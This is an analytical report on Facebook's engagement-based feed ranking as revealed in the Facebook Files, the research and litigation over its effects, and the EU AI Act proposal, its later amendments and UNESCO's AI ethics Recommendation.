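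That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new system rewarded BuzzFeed's most divisive work. He cited a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Those shares and comments would have given the post up to 870,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals or self-care did badly, and Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, which gave him a reason to complain, but Facebook's data scientists took his point seriously enough to include it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

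Internal memos reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A system that gives reshares extra weight will presumably spread more of whatever they contain, but this finding does not show by itself that the 2018 change increased the total amount of such content.

The most quoted finding came from Poland. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The party was unnamed and describing its own behaviour, and politicians may prefer to blame software for their tone. But the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and the Spanish parties admitted that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some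 European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

The security company Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This rise is harder to attribute to the ranking change, because the period begins before the change and the Catalan crisis would have made people angry anyway.

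### Downstream MSI and the angry reaction

Facebook's researchers traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI". Ordinary MSI ranking is based on how a viewer is likely to respond to a post. Downstream MSI also takes into account what may happen if the viewer reshares the post and other people comment on it or reshare it again. A post that seems likely to be reshared along a long chain of people gets a higher ranking from the start, even if the first viewer has little interest in it. People at the end of the chain often have no connection to the person who wrote the post.

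Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both in spring 2020 and was also making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. These tests are stronger evidence than the parties' complaints because Facebook changed one part of the system and measured the result.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. She reported his answer in a memo in April 2020: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The memo is her summary of a meeting, and Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much the wider change would have reduced MSI. Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for users' well-being,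 but two years later, by her account, a proposal to improve what users saw could not launch if it materially reduced MSI.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, replied that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such subjects now outweighed the benefits.

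*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. By then its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. After the final cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a leaked paper on a related test, which used "p(anger)", the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to reduce that reaction's influence.

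This fix had almost no downside for Facebook, but it did not change the larger incentive. Even with angry reactions worth zero, the attack on the politician in the example above would earn 320 points, twice as many as the baby photograph, because most of its score came from comments.

### Instagram and hate speech

Two other findings attracted as much attention as the ranking research, and Facebook disputed the meaning of both.

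In *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (2021), Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman of the Journal quoted an internal 2019 slide about Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing service: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who had said they already had body image issues. If half of all girls had such issues, for example, the figure would be one in six of all girls. The company also said that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers. It added that body image was the only one of 12 problems where more of the affected girls thought Instagram made the problem worse than thought it made the problem better.

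Facebook was right that the figure applied only to vulnerable girls, and it had worded the result badly on its own slide. The girls were also giving their opinion of what had affected them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Even so, a third of these girls said the product made them feel worse about their bodies. That is a serious finding, and the company had not told the public about it.

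The dispute over hate speech was also about which total Facebook's removals should be compared with. Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck reported in *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform* (2021) that an engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of hate speech views on Facebook. Another team put the figure at 3 to 5% in 2021. According to CBS News, a researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of the hate speech users posted in Afghanistan.

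Facebook answered that removals were the wrong thing to count, because the company also reduces the reach of posts without deleting them. It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech, which it put at about 0.05%. Both sets of numbers can be true, because most posts are about everyday subjects, so hate speech can be a tiny share of views even if the software misses nearly all of it.

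Prevalence is a reasonable measure of what an average user sees, but most users' exposure differs from the average. Even with a worldwide figure of 0.05%, prevalence could be much higher in Afghanistan, where Facebook had few tools for the local languages, or among people targeted for abuse. Gender Shades had found the same weakness in single accuracy scores for face analysis.

### Did the ranking system divide people?

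Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the researchers had made a weaker claim than the one he denied. They had written that the ranking system rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties responded. The leaked documents give little evidence on whether this made ordinary users more hostile to each other.

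The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics design studies with its staff. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random selection of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. This is consistent with an internal presentation from May 2018, quoted by Cameron and colleagues, according to which usage "immediately drops" without ranking. Users with the chronological feed also saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

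In a companion study of about 23,000 Facebook users, the same group removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events. Again, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation. The study is the closest public test of the reshare problem that worried Facebook's staff, and it supports their concern about what reshares contain.

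Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook was not running its usual system during the study. It had switched on emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and the critics found that the share of misinformation in people's feeds fell by about a quarter while these were active. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful version of the ranked one. This weakens the study's findings on exposure to untrustworthy sources. It is less clear that the measures would have hidden a large effect on polarisation.

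A more basic limit is that the studies changed only some users' feeds. A Polish party would not rewrite its posts because 20,000 Americans had a different feed. If the main damage came through what publishers and politicians chose to write, both groups would have been exposed to it, and comparing them could not reveal it. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, described the researchers' position as "independence by permission", because Meta decided what data existed and its staff handled it.

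*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) later tested changes to the feed on X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's permission or help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered posts, using a language model to identify those that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

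Two points is a small change, but it is a lot for ten days, and the researchers compared it to about three years of change in the US population. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow, fade or level off over a longer period. This study may have found an effect because it targeted hostile posts, while the 2020 studies reordered the whole feed or removed every reshare.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Neither switching to the ranked feed nor switching away from it significantly changed how users felt about the other party. Users who switched to the ranked feed did move towards conservative positions on some current issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. This is probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow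 conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Turning off a ranking system may therefore not undo its earlier effects, which is another problem for the 2020 studies.

Together, the experiments make it hard to claim that the ranking system was a main cause of political division, at least through its direct effect on readers. They also show that ranking can affect opinions and hostility, and that the size of the effect depends on which posts it promotes. Both X studies concern a different company's system, so they don't show what effect Facebook's had in 2018.

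### The court cases over harm to minors

US courts have mostly dealt with the harm to children that the Instagram research suggested. Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, claiming that the companies knowingly designed their products to addict young people. The claims concern features such as autoplay and infinite scroll more than the ranking of political posts. The companies deny the claims. At the first trial they insisted that scientific proof was lacking, The Public's Radio reported in *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman 3 million*.

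That trial, in Los Angeles, ended in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)).

The states' case relied more directly on internal research. In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, the first of 29 to do so. They alleged that Meta had kept minors hooked despite what its own researchers had told it (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Meta settled in the second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The wider deal covers 48 states, costs Meta up to $18 billion and requires changes to how its platforms work for young people (ABC News, *A look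 at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

Florida refused to join, and New Mexico had already won its own case. In March, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August a judge added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about misleading the public, not about minors. Hendricks (2026) writes in *No corporation is too powerful* that Facebook's deceptive statements covered privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and that the company repeated its promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico relied on the statements or suffered from them, and it plans to appeal.

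A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended before opening statements. TikTok and YouTube had settled weeks earlier, Meta settled in late October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that the terms are confidential. Sarah Gardner, a child safety advocate, told her that Snap had feared what its internal documents would reveal. Settlements compensate plaintiffs but keep such documents out of open court.

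## The European Commission's AI Act proposal and UNESCO's Recommendation

On 21 April 2021, five months before the Facebook Files, the European Commission proposed a law that would make companies check some AI systems before selling them, whereas the lawsuits against Meta are about harm that has already happened. The Commission, the European Union's executive, is the only body that can propose EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend and adopt them.

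The Commission considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector and mandatory requirements for every AI system. It settled on binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It based the proposal on EU product safety law, under which makers of toys, lifts and medical devices certify that their products meet set requirements. This origin explains many of the later criticisms. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) trace much of the wording to a 2008 decision on product safety.

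### How the proposal sorted AI systems

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines an AI system as software that uses a listed technique to produce "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. The techniques listed in Annex I include logic-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning, so a great deal of ordinary software qualifies. The proposal exempts purely military systems.

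The company would then check its system against four prohibited practices:

- using subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, due to age or disability, to distort behaviour with the same kind of harm
- social scoring by or for public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did
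- "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, such as live facial recognition on street cameras

The last ban had three exceptions. Police could search for crime victims such as missing children, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A country that wanted to use these exceptions had to pass its own law. A court or independent authority had to approve each use, in advance unless the case was urgent.

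A system that was not banned could still be high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law. It could also be high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within these areas, but not new areas.

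Most duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before sale, the provider had to assess and reduce risks, check its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It then had to certify that the system complied, attach the CE mark, and register stand-alone systems in a public database. After sale, it had to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

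Providers would check their own compliance for nearly all Annex III systems. Remote biometric identification systems would need assessment by an outside body, but only until official technical standards existed. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, would oversee systems once they were on the market.

The proposal would require only disclosure for some systems. Providers would have to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and users of emotion recognition or deepfakes would have to disclose this, with some exceptions. The remaining systems would face no new duties.

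The proposal set maximum fines of €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and for breaches of the data rules. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for breaking other rules, and €10 million or 2% for giving false information to the authorities. In each tier, the percentage becomes the higher figure once a company's turnover passes €500 million.

### Where fairness entered the text

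The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists reducing the risk of algorithmic discrimination among the proposal's aims, and Article 10 contains most of the provisions for doing so. It required the data for a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", including for the groups of people on whom the system would be used. Providers had to examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps. Under Article 13, they also had to tell customers how the system performed on those groups. These requirements were close to what fairness researchers had been asking for, and to the dataset documentation that the Stochastic Parrots paper recommended.

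Checking a system for racial bias is hard without data on people's race, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 10 of the proposed AI Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the exemption covered only these providers, so a company could not use it to test a lower-risk system for bias.

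Article 10 also did not say how to measure bias or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. It would not have covered the field's best-known case either. Gender Shades tested services that guessed people's gender from their faces, which the proposal called biometric categorisation. The Annex III entry on biometrics initially covered only remote identification, so those services would have faced only a disclosure requirement, unless someone used them for another purpose on the list.

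### Three systems under the April 2021 text

A tool that ranks job applications after learning from a company's past hiring decisions is plainly an AI system under the Commission's proposal. The bans do not cover a private employer's use of it, but it is high-risk because Annex III names software for screening or filtering applications. If most past recruits were men, the provider would have to notice this and deal with it before sale. The provider would itself certify that it had done so, however, and a rejected applicant would have no right under the proposal to complain to a regulator. Tools already on the market when the rules began to apply would be exempt until their design or purpose changed significantly.

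A social media feed counts as an AI system under the proposal, because the definition mentions recommendations. The bans on manipulation are unlikely to apply to it. Facebook's feed rewarded posts that people argued about, but the company was trying to increase interactions, and it would be very hard to show that Facebook set out to distort behaviour in a way that harmed a particular person. Annex III does not mention feeds, and none of the disclosure rules covers them. The proposal would therefore have placed no new duties on Facebook for its feed, the most influential AI system described in the Facebook Files.

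The European Commission deliberately left other manipulative practices affecting adults to data protection, consumer protection and digital services legislation, which it wrote could cover them. It had proposed the last of these, the draft Digital Services Act, in December 2020. The draft would have required the largest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and offer at least one option not based on profiling. It would also have required them to assess the risks their services posed to society, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

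The Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Its rule on data access partly addresses the complaint that outsiders can study platforms only with the companies' permission. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The April 2021 proposal was least suited to general-purpose language models such as GPT-3. Such a model counted as an AI system because it produces content. But whether a system was high-risk depended on the intended purpose stated by its provider, and a model that can write anything has no particular purpose. The data rules did not apply unless the developer offered the model for a use listed in Annex III. The deepfake rule covered images, audio and video, so machine-written text needed no label.

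Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the remaining rule, on chatbots, by imagining someone using GPT-3 to write Twitter posts. They wondered whether GPT-3's developer would have to end every output with "#bot". They also noted that a customer who adapted the model for a purpose such as screening applicants could legally become its provider. A small firm would then have to certify a model whose training data it had never seen, while the company that chose the data would have no obligations.

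### Too weak or too heavy

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the manipulation bans would have little practical effect. A provider broke them only if it meant to distort behaviour and the distortion was likely to harm an individual physically or psychologically. Few companies would admit to intending this. Harm also often builds up gradually, with no single event serious enough to prove. The text also excluded distortion caused by factors outside the provider's control, such as the way users treat each other. A Commission official illustrated the bans with an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel too long and a talking doll that leads children into dangerous games. If those were the best examples, the bans were probably not aimed at anything companies were doing.

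The ban on live facial recognition also had gaps. Police could still run the same software on recordings, for instance to identify people after a protest. European companies could keep selling live systems abroad, since the ban covered only police use in Europe.

Enforcement looked weak. The detailed rules would come from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights, and providers would assess their own compliance. The European Commission expected supervision to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff per country. Those staff would have to inspect products, look for undisclosed deepfakes and scrutinise welfare algorithms. The two lawyers called the estimate dangerously optimistic, which seems right.

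Their most surprising objection was that the proposal might reduce protection. An EU law that fully harmonises a field stops member states from setting stricter rules in it. The proposal covered all AI systems but put duties on only a few, so countries might have been unable to regulate the rest. A national limit on the carbon footprint of AI products, for example, would have needed the Commission's approval under narrow exceptions, and France's transparency rules for public-sector algorithms were also at risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were interpreting an unclear text, and they were more confident about rules on selling AI than about rules on using it. But preventing national restrictions was one of the proposal's declared aims.

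Businesses made the opposite complaint. The European Commission reports that respondents to its public consultation warned against duplication, conflicting obligations and overregulation. The broad definition of AI supported this complaint, because a firm might have to pay for legal advice just to learn that it had no obligations. The requirement that data be "free of errors" supported it too, since hardly any real dataset meets that standard, though the preamble required only that data be "sufficiently" free of errors.

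The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5 and 9% of the system's price. Most companies could afford this if the estimate was right, but it came from the Commission, which had proposed the law.

The two complaints are compatible because the proposal required a lot of paperwork for a short list of uses but imposed almost no requirements on social media feeds and language models, the subjects of the loudest disputes of 2021.

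### What became of the proposal

In late 2021, a compromise text from the Council of the European Union extended the proposal's ban on social scoring to private companies. A larger change, the addition of rules for general-purpose models, followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which leaving these models out was no longer tenable. The final AI Act, published on 12 July 2024, has a chapter that requires their developers to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers must also test a model for serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 needed. The chapter has applied since August 2025.

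The Act also deals with some of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's other criticisms. Its manipulation ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if that was not the objective, although the harm must now be "significant". People can complain to a market surveillance authority, and member states may keep stricter laws that protect workers. Recruitment tools are still high-risk (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Social media feeds are not on the high-risk list. Parliament voted in 2023 to add those of the largest platforms, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

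The fairness protections became somewhat weaker. The top fine rose to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but it applies only to prohibited practices. The maximum fine for breaching the data rules fell to €15 million or 3%, and data now has to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, though some accounts date the adoption to May. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months,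 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The job-screening tool will come under the rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which the Commission had expected in 2024 or 2025, were late. The EU had left the practical detail to the standards bodies, so it could not easily apply its own rules until they had finished. The other reasons were that countries had been slow to set up their authorities and that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". Critics who predicted overregulation can fairly cite that last admission, though the late standards and slow authorities were partly responsible for the extra burden.

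The 2026 regulation also lets providers and deployers of other AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under the same safeguards, which closes the gap Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had noticed. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by denying bad intent, as it could have under the manipulation bans of 2021. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

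### UNESCO's Recommendation

While the EU was negotiating, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a much broader text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). States apply it "on a voluntary basis". The Recommendation is dated 23 November 2021, but news reports say it was adopted on 24 or 25 November, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) also gives the 25th.

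The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It then lists ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It turns these values and principles into tasks for governments in eleven policy areas, including data, gender, health and labour. It gives no fixed definition of AI because UNESCO expected any definition to go out of date.

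The Recommendation's main practical tool is the ethical impact assessment. Governments should set up a procedure, especially for public authorities, to predict how an AI system will affect people's rights, workers and the environment, with particular attention to marginalised groups. The assessment should examine the algorithms, the data and the design process, involve citizens and include an external review. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them. Public bodies should also consider whether using AI is appropriate at all, which the EU's procedure for certifying products did not require.

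UNESCO wants developers to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results and wants victims to have an effective remedy. It says governments should require developers to disclose and combat stereotypes in their data and output, and should encourage datasets that show how they were collected. UNESCO also calls for whistleblower protection and for companies to assess the carbon footprint of their systems, two matters that had been central to the disputes at Google and Facebook. The Commission's proposal left carbon footprints to voluntary codes.

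| | AI Act proposal (April 2021) | UNESCO's Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Binding on companies and public bodies once adopted | Voluntary |
| Scope | AI sold or used in the EU, with most duties limited to high-risk systems | All AI, from research to disposal, in all member states |
| Enforcement | National authorities, with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover | Reports by states, without penalties |
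| Treatment of bias | Representative data and checks for bias, in high-risk systems only | Reasonable efforts against bias, and a remedy for victims, in all systems |

The boldest provision in the text is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It has no exceptions for the police and applies to companies as well as governments. The signatories gave up very little by accepting it, because the Recommendation does not define "mass surveillance" and any government can say that its own programme is something else. China adopted the Recommendation along with the other signatories. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a French company that sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police and a Dutch company that sold software for analysing facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security.

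The argument for having such a standard anyway is that critics can hold their government to it. A journalist or opposition politician can point out that the state has agreed that mass surveillance is wrong, and a country without any AI law has a list of what one should contain. UNESCO notes that poorer countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, and they took part in writing this text. But this pressure depends on people being able to criticise their government safely, so it is likely to work worst in the countries where surveillance is heaviest.

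UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report what they have done about its recommendations, but they are not obliged to act on them. UNESCO also promised a readiness assessment, a method for "interested" states to examine their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Completing one is a useful start, but it does not commit a government to changing its laws or surveillance practices.

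The United States, home to most of the companies in these disputes, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and did not take part in adopting the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.
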